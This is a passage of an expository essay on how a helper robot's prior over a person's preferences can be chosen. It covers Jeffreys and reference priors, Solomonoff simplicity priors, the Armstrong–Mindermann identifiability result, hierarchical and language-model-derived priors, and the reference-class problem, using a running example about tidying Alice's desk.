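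Jaynes's symmetry argument leads to a different prior for the same p. He imagined a crowd whose members held every sort of belief about the probability of success. New evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. He reasoned that if the crowd as a whole is completely ignorant, the spread of its opinions should be the same afterwards. Multiplying the odds adds a constant to the log odds, t, so the prior must be flat in t, which makes it proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)) in terms of p.

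That prior doesn't sum to one, and a robot that used it would conclude from one tidying that Alice always tidies. Jaynes defended this behavior with an example from chemistry. If one sample of an unknown compound dissolves in water, we infer at once that the rest will. He thought the prior suited someone who was not yet sure that both outcomes were possible. Designers know that Alice is less consistent than a compound, so the Jeffreys prior suits her better. After one tidying, it gives a probability of 3/4 that she will tidy next time.

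### When the experiment changes the prior

Now let β vary, and let u be the utility difference in fixed units, so that t = βu. The Jeffreys prior over u is

f(u) = β / (2π cosh(βu/2)),

with a standard deviation of π/β.

| β | Standard deviation of u | Probability that u is beyond ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 45% |
| 1 | 3.1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 84% |

The prior over what Alice wants widens as her choices become noisier. Noisy choices can reveal only large differences in utility, so the rule spreads its probability over large differences. But this means a robot that expects Alice to make more mistakes also starts out thinking that she cares more strongly, one way or the other. If β is also unknown and the robot watches only this one choice, the rule gives no prior, because her behavior depends only on the product βu, which makes the determinant that the rule uses for two unknowns zero.

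At the desk, u is 3w − 2. With w between 0 and 10/11 and β = 2, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 34% that tidying is right. The designer who works with w and the one who works with r both get this figure, whereas their even priors gave 27% and 80%. This agreement is an improvement, but the figure depends on where the robot is about to watch Alice. The 34% assumes it will watch her at her desk. If it will instead watch her at a shelf, where tidying gains 1 unit of neatness and loses only 1 unit of undisturbed papers, the same rule applied to the same w gives a probability of 26% that she wants her desk tidied.

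The Jeffreys prior even depends on how the robot plans to decide when to stop watching. If it plans to watch for ten days, the prior for p is Beta(1/2, 1/2). If it plans to watch until Alice has tidied three times, the prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)). Suppose she tidies on three of the first ten days, including the tenth, so that the robot stops on the tenth day under either plan. It then estimates p at 0.32 under the first plan and 0.29 under the second, from the same observations.

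Critics say this is incoherent as a state of belief. Suppose a coin toss decides which plan the robot follows. The robot learns nothing about Alice from the toss, yet its probabilities about her depend on how the coin lands. A subjective Bayesian would say that the robot has one opinion or the other about Alice before it starts watching her.

In *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), the statistician José Bernardo defends these priors against such objections. He agrees that probability measures personal belief and that every prior reflects some knowledge. But he treats these priors as functions to put into Bayes' rule so that the data dominate the result, not as beliefs. What it takes for the data to dominate naturally depends on how one collects them. People can then use the posterior as a benchmark for the conclusions they reach from their own priors.

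This is a good defense of using the Jeffreys prior in a scientific report, where readers can bring their own opinions. It works less well for a robot, which has to act on its posterior. Bernardo said he would not always be prepared to bet in line with such posteriors. When the robot tidies Alice's desk on Tuesday after a single observation, it is making that kind of bet, with very little data to outweigh the prior.

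Jeffreys also came to claim less for his priors, as Kass and Wasserman (1996) describe in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*. In 1931 he wrote that a given body of data fixes one probability, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. By the 1950s he allowed that there might be many equally good methods, and that scientists could choose one by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. Two design teams could adopt such a convention and agree about Alice, but they would be responsible for adopting it. Kass and Wasserman think Jeffreys's rules are reasonable when data are plentiful, but warn that any default prior is dangerous when observations are few relative to the number of unknowns, as they usually are for a robot with a new owner.

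### Reference priors and the quantity of interest

When there are several unknowns, Jeffreys's general rule can give results that he himself found unacceptable. For many unknown means with a common spread, it implies that 30 observations estimate each of ten means as precisely as they would estimate a single one. Jeffreys made an exception for such cases.

Flat priors have similar trouble. Suppose a robot measures how much Alice cares about each of 100 things, with an error of about 1 unit each time, and sums the squares to get an overall strength of feeling. If she cares about none of them, the right total is 0. With a flat prior on each of the 100 values, the robot will estimate about 200. The measurement errors contribute 100, since their squares are never negative, and the robot's remaining uncertainty contributes another 100. A prior that looks neutral about each thing Alice might want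 is very opinionated about how much she wants overall. (Charles Stein published the statistical version of this example in 1959.)

Bernardo developed reference priors to address difficulties like these. One chooses a quantity of interest, then looks for the prior that the data are expected to change the most, as measured by the relative entropy between posterior and prior when the number of repeated observations goes to infinity. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) makes this idea rigorous in general and shows how to calculate the prior under weak conditions. For one unknown in a well-behaved problem, such as Alice's choice, the result is the Jeffreys prior.

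When a model has several unknowns, the prior depends on which quantity one wants to estimate. The standard prior for a normal distribution works well for estimating either its mean or its standard deviation. But Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid showed in 1972 that, for the ratio of the two, it gives a posterior that no prior on the ratio could have produced from the relevant part of the data alone. Bernardo took this and similar paradoxes to rule out a single objective prior for each model, leaving at most one for each quantity of interest.

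A statistician writing a paper can name that quantity, but the robot in an assistance game uses one prior, P₀, for every decision. On Monday it may need to know whether Alice prefers neatness to undisturbed papers, and on Tuesday how much she cares about the house altogether. Separate reference priors for the two questions might assign different probabilities to the same preferences, leaving the robot with no single distribution for computing the expected value of a plan that covers both days. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, argues that statisticians should trust formal objective methods and be more wary of casual ones, such as using a flat prior out of habit. Even if the robot's designers follow that advice, they still have to decide which question to prioritize.

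### The symmetries of a utility function

Designers could also ignore the experiment and look for symmetries in preferences themselves. Utility functions have two, shifts and positive rescalings. By Jaynes's reasoning, the prior should be flat over shifts and proportional to 1/s over the scale s. The flat prior does little harm, because shifts cancel when the robot compares two actions. The prior over scale is more troublesome because it gives equal weight to every doubling of s, and there are infinitely many doublings in both directions, so it can't be made to sum to one.

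Jaynes regarded such a function as a "pre-prior", which supplies the reference measure for maximum entropy but doesn't describe anyone's knowledge. In practice, he said, we always know something about the range. But the choice of range has large effects for utilities. If s lies between 1/10 and 10, its average under this prior is about 2. If s lies between 1/1,000 and 1,000, the average is about 72, and the robot will give Alice's preferences correspondingly more weight against anything whose value doesn't depend on s. Designers could instead give every utility function the same scale, but that requires a way to compare scales between hypotheses.

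Another possible symmetry is the one behind the principle of indifference, applied here to the names of the outcomes. Under it, every outcome has the same distribution of utility, and so the same average. A tidy desk, an untidy desk and a desk on fire are all equally good in expectation. The Jeffreys prior has the same feature for any pair of options, because it is symmetric around t = 0: before it has seen Alice do anything, the robot gives even odds that she would rather burn the desk than tidy it. (Such a robot may still have reason to keep its options open while it learns.)

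We all know that Alice almost certainly doesn't want a fire. A prior that treats outcomes as interchangeable discards this knowledge for the sake of a symmetry that human preferences don't have. Designers can restrict the symmetry to outcomes that are alike from Alice's point of view, such as which of two identical folders holds her receipts. But to identify those outcomes, they have to know a good deal about Alice, or at least about people like her.

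## Favouring simple accounts of what people value

A prior built on symmetry puts a tidy desk and a burning one on the same footing. Another objective answer ranks hypotheses from the start, by how simple they are. Ockham's razor, the old advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well, comes without numbers. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff supplied some. Write every hypothesis as a computer program, and give hypothesis h the weight

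2^(−K(h)),

where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. The result is the universal prior. Each extra bit halves the weight, just as each extra coin toss halves the chance of getting a particular sequence of heads and tails. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one, and one can divide by their total to get probabilities. A version that counts all the programs for a sequence agrees with the usual mixture up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes.

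The best argument for this prior is that it leaves out nothing a computer could represent and still predicts well. Every computable hypothesis has a program, so every one has some probability, and nobody has to draw up a list. The guarantee about prediction is short enough to derive, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, state it for the case of watching a system act. Suppose the true hypothesis d has a program of ℓ bits. The universal mixture M contains d with weight 2^(−ℓ), so the probability that M gives to any series of observations is at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that d gives. Taking logarithms,

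log₂ 1/M(data) − log₂ 1/d(data) ≤ ℓ.

The left side is the extra loss from not knowing the truth. If the truth about Alice's behavior takes 100 bits to describe, a robot that starts from the universal prior loses at most 100 bits more than one that already knew the truth, however long it watches her. Marcus Hutter built a mathematical theory of intelligence on this prior and concluded in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that it solves the problem of the unknown prior for induction.

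### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language. According to the invariance theorem, any two languages that can run every computable procedure have a constant c such that

|K₁(h) − K₂(h)| ≤ c for every hypothesis h.

This is because one can write an interpreter for either language in the other. Putting the interpreter in front of a program lets that program run in the other language and adds only a fixed length. This also makes the problem of the weight w and the exchange rate r less serious. A short program converts between w and r, so a hypothesis about Alice has nearly the same complexity in both descriptions.

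But a few bits make a big difference to a probability. Alice tidies on 69% of days if w = 0.8 and on 17% if w = 0.4. Suppose the shortest programs for these two hypotheses take 12 and 17 bits in language N, and 17 and 12 bits in language P. The 5-bit difference gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of w = 0.8 under N, and 32 to 1 in favour of w = 0.4 under P. Each day that Alice tidies multiplies the odds on w = 0.8 by about 4.1.

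| Days in a row that Alice has tidied | Probability of w = 0.8, language N | Probability of w = 0.8, language P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 2 | over 0.99 | 0.35 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.97 |

The robot needs a probability above 2/3 to tidy. With language N it tidies before it has seen Alice do anything, and with language P it waits for three days of evidence. After five days, the robots using N and P nearly agree. But the theorem puts no general limit on c. If the lengths differed by 1,000 bits instead of 5, Alice would have to tidy for 492 days in a row to persuade the robot using P.

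Simplicity priors based on different programming languages can still disagree after all the evidence available before the robot has to act. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares the hypothesis that a string of zeros will continue with the hypothesis that it will turn into ones. The first has the shorter program in an ordinary language, but the second does in a suitably odd one. Similarly, Alice might want a tidy desk always, or only until she retires. Nothing she does before retirement bears on which is true, so what the robot expects her to want afterwards depends on the language.

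Neth grants the usual reply that all universal priors almost surely converge in the long run, but points out that nobody can use a universal prior, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every output. People have to use approximations, for example by stopping the search after a fixed time, and these need not converge. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can construct a sequence whose next step is always one to which the prior assigns no more than an even chance. This sequence is also computable, but the prior assigns the whole sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations may assign probability zero to different sequences, in which case at least one of them assigns some probability to shared evidence driving them towards total disagreement.

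### Simplicity priors over utility functions

Hutter's theory applies the prior to the world, not to what anyone wants. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which he wrote with Shane Legg, weights each possible environment by 2 to the power of minus its complexity, while the agent's goal is supplied from outside as a reward. But in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he acknowledged that, except in special cases, we don't know the utility function in advance either.

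In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, based on what it has observed. The *value learning* entry on the forum LessWrong compares his agent to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Dewey's definition works with any prior over the pool. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, also left the prior to the designer. Their agent was meant to learn a utility function from rewards without tampering with its own reward sensor, and their method requires its beliefs about utility to match its beliefs about rewards whenever the sensor is working properly. They listed as an open question whether universal priors over both could be made to match. Their experiment covered only ten utility functions, not all computable ones, and used a prior that favoured those with fewer terms.

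Orseau and colleagues went furthest, suggesting "universal" inverse reinforcement learning with Solomonoff's prior over reward functions. They wanted to tell from something's movements whether it is an agent pursuing a goal or a device that merely reacts. Their experiments used four goals, one for each colored balloon in a small grid. They noticed that with some priors everything might look like an agent, and proposed to compensate by weighting a utility function of length ℓ by 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) generalizes the weight to 2^(−λℓ) without fixing λ. In the example of Alice's desk, λ = 2 would turn the 32 to 1 odds into 1,024 to 1. The designer therefore has to choose how much simplicity matters and which language to measure it in.

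We also have less reason to expect simplicity in what people want than in the laws of physics. "Only neatness counts" (w = 1) takes fewer bits to write down than w = 0.81, so a simplicity prior gives single-minded versions of Alice more probability than more ordinary ones. Evidence can overcome this, since picking out one of a hundred values of w takes only about seven bits. But a robot with little evidence would be biased towards thinking she cares about only one thing.

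### Separating what Alice wants from how she plans

A robot that has to help Alice needs to know which parts of her behavior serve her wants and which are mistakes, not just predict what she will do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, published at NeurIPS 2018) that a preference for simplicity can't separate the two.

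Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which is a choice of action for every state, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. A pair fits the person if p(R) equals the policy π that the person follows. They assume that the robot already knows π perfectly, to set aside the difficulty of gathering data.

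Their opening result is that for any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes a line: choose the planner that produces π no matter what reward function it receives. So behavior alone rules out no reward function. They combine this with an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others, on which any policy the robot adopts has, under some reward function, at least half of the largest possible regret. (Regret is the reward lost by not acting optimally.)

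One would hope that most of these pairs are contrived and that a simplicity prior would remove them. Suppose Alice likes a tidy desk but often puts off tidying it. The table lists this explanation of her behavior and four others that predict exactly the same actions.

| What Alice wants | How she plans | What a robot serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| a tidy desk | fairly well, but puts off dull jobs | tidy when she has put it off |
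| nothing at all | does what Alice does, regardless of wants | anything |
| to do exactly what she does | perfectly | copy her, delays included |
| to avoid exactly what she does | perfectly badly | the opposite of what she does |
| an untidy desk | the reverse of the plan in the top row | mess up the desk |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the three explanations in the middle rows are about as simple as any. Given the simplest pair that fits, a short program can calculate π by applying the planner to the reward function. From π, another short program can build the planner that always outputs π, or the reward function that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. Each of these explanations therefore takes at most a few bits more to describe than the simplest pair. The proof assumes that the language is "reasonable", which they define as able to express such operations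 briefly. They acknowledge that some languages are not. For example, one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single digit 0.

On the same condition, they prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function hardly changes the complexity. In the desk example, tidying is worth 3w − 2, and the reverse, 2 − 3w, takes as many symbols. Reversing a planner that picks the best option can be as simple as changing "max" to "min" in Python, which is equally long. If the robot knows that w is 0.8 but considers it equally likely that Alice picks the best option and values tidying at 0.4, or that she picks the worst and values it at −0.4, then the expected value of tidying is zero, and no amount of watching her will change it.

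The last step is a conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is considerably *more* complex than the absurd ones. If it were 100 bits longer, the prior would make it about 10^30 times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable explanation has to specify how large each bias is in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A reasonable explanation also depends on judgments that vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of the questions. Finally, they note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes and have not found one.

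### How far the result goes

A serious objection to the conjecture is that the shortest description of behavior as complicated as Alice's may be one that includes what she actually wants and how she actually plans. The absurd explanations are built from her behavior, so they would then be slightly longer than the real one. Critics add that an argument like the one for the conjecture would also defeat simplicity in physics. One can "explain" the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens, but few scientists lose confidence in simplicity because of that.

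Defenders of the result reply that a reasonable explanation also specifies which of Alice's actions are mistakes. This takes additional bits unless a short program can calculate the mistakes from her behavior. Nobody knows whether one exists, so I consider the conjecture only plausible.

The proof about reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it also has a gap, because "about as simple" allows a difference of a few bits. In a language where picking the worst option took 5 bits more to describe than picking the best, the odds would be 32 to 1 that Alice wants what she seems to want, and tidying her desk would have an expected value of about 0.38, which is easily enough to justify doing it. But the robot would then be helping her only because somebody chose a language in which it is easier to describe people as pursuing what they want than as frustrating it.

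Measuring simplicity by computing time as well as length doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the "wants nothing" explanation still counts as simple, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two absurd explanations also still count as simple if planners can read the code of a reward function. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex. This would exclude all three explanations, but other absurd explanations could meet the requirement by dividing the absurdity between the planner and the reward function.

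### Adding assumptions about planners

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would let a robot infer the rest from data.

One of their suggestions is to look at how a person reaches a decision. They imagine a poker player with a full house who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same action. If an observer could see that her reasoning used the cards and ignored his manner, the first explanation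 would be much more plausible. But this requires knowing which processes in her brain represent the cards, which is also a hard problem.

Another suggestion, from online discussion of the result, is an "evolutionary prior" over planners. It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn on randomly chosen reward functions, with simpler functions more likely to be chosen. Planners with higher scores get higher probabilities, on the reasoning that creatures that are generally good at getting what they want are more likely to exist.

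A small example shows how this helps. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want her desk tidy or untidy, and an outcome scores 1 if it is what she wants and −1 if it isn't. She has one of four possible planners. One always picks the option she wants and scores 1, one always picks the other option and scores −1, one always tidies, and one never tidies. The last two score 0 on average. If all four planners are equally likely, seeing Alice tidy leaves the probability that she wants a tidy desk at 50%. If each planner's prior probability is instead proportional to exp(2 × score), seeing her tidy raises that probability to 88%.

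The prior breaks the tie between Alice's wants and their reverse, but the multiplier of 2 is arbitrary. A multiplier of 1 would give 73%, and 5 would give 99%. The score also doesn't count against the explanation that Alice plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what she does, since a perfect planner gets the highest score. Only the simplicity prior over reward functions counts against that explanation, because a reward function that copies her whole policy is long. Averaging over "random" reward functions also requires a distribution over them, which again depends on the choice of language.

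Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a test that rules out all the absurd explanations together. It measures how complex a policy must be to do at least as well as the observed one by a given utility function. The observed behavior counts as strongly goal-directed if every such policy is much more complex than the utility function and the agent's beliefs combined. A utility function that copies Alice's behavior fails because it is as complex as the behavior. The explanation that she wants nothing fails because every simple policy does as well as hers, and the explanation that she wants the reverse of what she seems to want fails because simple policies do better. But the test also assumes that people tend to succeed at getting what they want, so it will be less useful where they regularly fail.

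More recent work adds information about the person. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) discusses a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An AI that knows Ben hates anchovies can infer that he probably made a mistake. The paper proposes extending such inferences by using the rational connections between a person's values, so that knowing some of them helps to predict others. However, the AI must first have learned from somewhere that Ben hates anchovies before it can infer his mistake.

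## Taking the prior from facts about people

A shopkeeper who has never met Ben can make a decent guess about whether he wants anchovies, because the shop's records show how many other people buy them. Designers of AI systems have records too, including surveys, sales figures and decades of studies of how people choose. A prior that represents ignorance uses none of this evidence. On the opposite view, the prior should be an estimate of what people want, which means it can be wrong. A designer whose prior is that 70% of customers want tidy desks has made a mistake if only 40% do.

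Both objective and subjective Bayesians have some reason to take the prior from facts about people. Objective Bayesians such as Williamson hold that known frequencies constrain the prior. Subjective Bayesians would usually follow known frequencies themselves, though they don't require anyone to.

### Learning from earlier customers

Hierarchical Bayesian learning estimates how preferences vary across a population and uses the result as the prior for a new person. Let φ stand for the make-up of the population, such as the share of customers who want tidy desks. The robot starts with a distribution over φ, called a hyperprior, and updates it on everyone it serves. Its prior for the next person averages over whatever it still doesn't know about φ:

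P(θ_new | earlier people) = Σ P(θ_new | φ) × P(φ | earlier people).

The earlier robot considers only w = 0.8 (tidying is worth 0.4) and w = 0.4 (tidying is worth −0.8), so it tidies when the probability of w = 0.8 is more than 2/3. Suppose it has served 20 customers long enough to learn each one's w, and 14 had w = 0.8. If its hyperprior made every share of such customers from 0 to 1 equally likely, its probability that the next customer, Alice, has w = 0.8 is (14 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.68. This is just above 2/3, so it tidies her desk when it first arrives. If it then sees her leave an untidy desk alone (with β = 2, as before), the probability drops to 0.44 and the robot stops tidying.

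The hyperprior is also a prior, and somebody has to choose it. A more cautious designer might start the robot off as though it had already seen 20 customers who split evenly. The same records then give 24/40, or 0.60, and the robot leaves Alice's desk alone. But with 2,000 customers, of whom 1,400 wanted tidy desks, both hyperpriors give about 0.70. The approach's main strength is that the choice of hyperprior hardly matters when records are plentiful.

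Customer records can't establish that Alice resembles the other customers, however many there are. The calculation treats her as what de Finetti called "exchangeable" with them, meaning that the robot's probabilities would stay the same if she swapped places with any of them. This is a judgment about Alice, and the result depends heavily on it.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, gave an early version of this for machines that learn rewards from behavior. They assumed that each demonstrator's reward function came from a common but unknown distribution, placed a hyperprior on that distribution, and updated it on all the demonstrations together. (Empirical Bayes, which takes less computation, picks the single population distribution that fits best and ignores the remaining uncertainty about it.) In simulations with 20 tasks, they compared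 this hierarchical model with one that assumed all demonstrators shared a single reward function. As demonstrations accumulated, the hierarchical model found better policies, while the shared-reward model's policies slowly got worse. The test favored the hierarchical model, since the simulated rewards came from the kind of hierarchical distribution it assumed.

### Houses and flights

The house-building assistant in *AssistanceZero* also has a prior that came from people. In an earlier project, CraftAssist, researchers asked participants to build any house they liked in Minecraft and recorded the results. Laidlaw and colleagues used these houses as goals, shrinking those that were up to twice the size of their grid. They trained a neural network to predict, from what the builder had done so far, which type of block belonged in each position, rather than writing the prior down as a formula.

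They then tried the assistant on 16 real people. The participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. But the study assigned each participant a house to build from the part of the dataset that the assistant had not trained on, so the prior was roughly correct by design. This is good evidence that an assistant can use a complicated prior. The study could not test whether the next user will want a house like those in CraftAssist or something else, such as a bridge.

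*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when a flight-booking assistant's prior does not match its users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, a user may have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 624 types of user, excluding the type with no preferences at all. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built a "Bayesian Assistant" that starts with equal probability on all 624 types and applies Bayes' rule exactly.

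With simulated users drawn evenly from the 624 types, the Bayesian Assistant picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open language model, stayed at 37%, barely above chance, and Llama 3 70B, the best language model tested, reached 58%. Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma to imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and it reached 76%. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it reached only 61%, apparently because a model also learns how unsure to be from the Assistant's guesses.

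However, an even spread over the 624 types describes air travelers poorly. It gives a user the same 40% probability of preferring expensive flights as of preferring cheap ones. When Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to act as users, the untrained language models did well almost at once, although they still learned nothing from one round to the next. They probably did well because most people want similar things from a flight, and the models had already learned what those things are from their general training. When asked about the preferences of a user it had never met, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave answers that leaned toward cheap, short flights that leave early. Those answers didn't come from a designed survey, which makes language models a tempting but slightly worrying source of priors.

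### Language models in place of a survey

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested this source directly. The method gives a language model a description of a choice and, optionally, of the person who will make it, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes by train in second class. The model answers in units it can reason about, such as how many Swiss francs she would pay to save an hour. A formula converts the answers into the weights of a noisily rational chooser, which become the center of a bell-shaped prior with a fixed width. The system then learns by Bayes' rule.

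They compared this with a prior centered on zero, under which a person is as likely to like something as to dislike it, and with hierarchical priors fitted to hundreds of other people's choices. The table shows the percentage of choices that each prior predicted correctly before the system had any data on the person's choices.

| Choices | Centered on zero | Language model, task only | Language model, told about the person | Other people's choices | Other people's choices, plus facts about the person |
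|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity trips | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Electric or gasoline car, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer, US | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

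The prior centered on zero, which represents ignorance, did worse than picking at random on the two sets of trips, because averaging over it favors options with extreme times or prices. The language model did better than this prior on every dataset, though real data usually did better still. Arcanjo and colleagues worked out how many people one would have to survey to do as well as the language model. They found it would take between about 6 and 40 people, depending on the dataset, using a score that penalizes confident mistakes. Using simple accuracy, it would take 6 or fewer for every dataset except beer. They used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, and tried others of similar or smaller size, so a leading model might match a larger survey.

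The language model was also far too confident. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each answer, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned from the Swiss travelers as fast as it did with their fixed width. A system that used the original ranges would have started with overconfident estimates for each traveler and revised them slowly.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also found problems with priors. They showed language models the results of biased coin flips and found that the models departed from Bayes' rule mainly because they started with bad priors, while their updating was broadly sound. The flight experiments found poor updating as well as bad priors, perhaps because inferring the reasons for a choice is harder than counting heads.

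If a language model supplies the prior, designers need a way to find and change it. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models from the flight study. The version of Gemma that had imitated the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it on 84% of recommendations, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers could read approximate beliefs about the user from the activity in its middle layers. They could also insert a different prior and shift the recommendations to some extent, but no single layer or position in the text accounted for the whole effect. Designers can therefore partly inspect the prior in such a model, but it is much harder to edit than P₀ in an assistance game.

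It also matters whose preferences the models have learned. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations, which found that models tuned on human ratings agree most with liberal, well-paid and well-educated respondents. Telling a model to answer as a member of an underrepresented group did not fully correct this. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) found a similar slant in six small models he trained on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main candidates' programs in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted new choices better than a rule that people always choose their own candidate's policy, but were more accurate for liberals and people with college degrees.

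*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models and compared 840 responses with survey data from ten countries. All three models were more individualist than the survey respondents in every country except Japan, with the largest difference for Nigeria. For Japan, they were less individualist than the respondents because they followed an old stereotype of the country. The gap between models and surveys was widest on marriage and the roles of men and women, where a wrong guess about someone's values can do more harm than it would in booking a flight.

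A survey has a sampling plan, so we can tell whom it left out. A language model's prior describes a population that nobody selected, made up of people who write a lot of text and people whom companies hire to rate answers. It seems reasonable to use such a prior for the first few users of a new product, where the alternative is a prior centered on zero. For anything more important, asking 40 people is a better option and is not expensive.

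### What evolution might add

Evolutionary psychology is another proposed source. Natural selection has left most people with a dislike of pain and hunger, an attachment to their children, and some sense of fairness. Some writers on AI alignment suggest that an AI should start from these shared dispositions and take no view where people differ. (This is a prior over what people want, whereas the "evolutionary prior" over planners concerned how well they pursue it.) The prior could also include conditional claims. If growing up in danger reliably led people to care more about social cohesion and less about individual freedom, the AI could use someone's childhood as evidence about their values.

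Evolution gives good reasons for confidence about people's preferences regarding fires, but very little guidance about their preferences regarding desks. Critics add that shared ancestry doesn't imply shared values. People inherit different blood types, and they might also inherit different moral temperaments. Selection has probably also left people inclined to favor their own group over strangers, and few designers would want an AI to assume that Alice endorses every inclination she has inherited. Evolution may explain why she has an urge without showing that she would want help acting on it. An evolutionary prior is therefore most useful for ruling out bizarre hypotheses, and surveys can rule out most of these with fewer assumptions about prehistoric life.

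### Alice the lawyer

Even with good data about people, the designer must decide which people to count. Suppose that 70% of a cleaning service's customers want their desks tidied, but only 30% of lawyers do. Alice is a customer and a lawyer, and nobody has data on people who are both.

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. Every person has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be more frequent in some of them than in others. Venn imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it, and asked whether one should send John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, there. Hans Reichenbach, who thought of probabilities as frequencies, later called such a class a reference class, and the difficulty is now known as the reference-class problem.

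The two figures for Alice put almost no limit on the answer. If there are 1,000 customers, 1,000 lawyers and 50 people who are both, then all 50 might want tidy desks, or none of them, and the figures of 70% and 30% could still be right. Getting a number requires another assumption. As before, let w = 0.8 mean "wants the desk tidied" and w = 0.4 be the alternative.

| How the designer sets the prior | Probability that Alice wants it tidied | Expected value of tidying | What the robot does |
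|---|---|---|---|
| Count her as a customer | 70% | +0.04 | tidies |
| Count her as a lawyer | 30% | −0.44 | leaves the desk |
| Average the two | 50% | −0.20 | leaves the desk |
| Combine them as independent clues, if 20% of all people want tidy desks | 80% | +0.16 | tidies |
| Combine them as independent clues, if 80% of all people do | 20% | −0.56 | leaves the desk |

The answers in the last two rows fall outside the range from 30% to 70% because both facts about the person shift the probability in the same direction. If only 20% of people in general want their desks tidied, being a lawyer makes it slightly more likely that someone does, being a customer makes it much more likely, and being both makes it more likely still. The calculation multiplies the odds for the two groups and divides by the odds for everyone. It is correct only if, among people who want tidy desks, lawyers are no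 more or less likely than others to be customers, and likewise among people who don't. Maximum entropy, given only the two percentages, implies the same independence and also that half of all people want tidy desks, which gives an answer of 50%.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that nearly all the main interpretations of probability face a version of this problem, not just the one that defines probability as frequency. The exceptions, such as the most permissive kind of subjectivism, escape because they say too little about which probabilities to hold to offer any guidance. Hájek suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic. There is a probability that Alice wants a tidy desk given that she is a customer, and another given that she is a lawyer, but no further fact about which is *the* probability. This seems right as philosophy, but the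 robot still has to use one of them to decide what to do with the desk.

A subjective Bayesian would sensibly tell the robot to use everything it knows, and therefore to use the probability for customers who are lawyers. But no records exist for that group, so the probability must come from the robot's prior about how the two traits interact. The designer was hoping to get the prior from facts about people.

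### Narrower classes, pooling and asking

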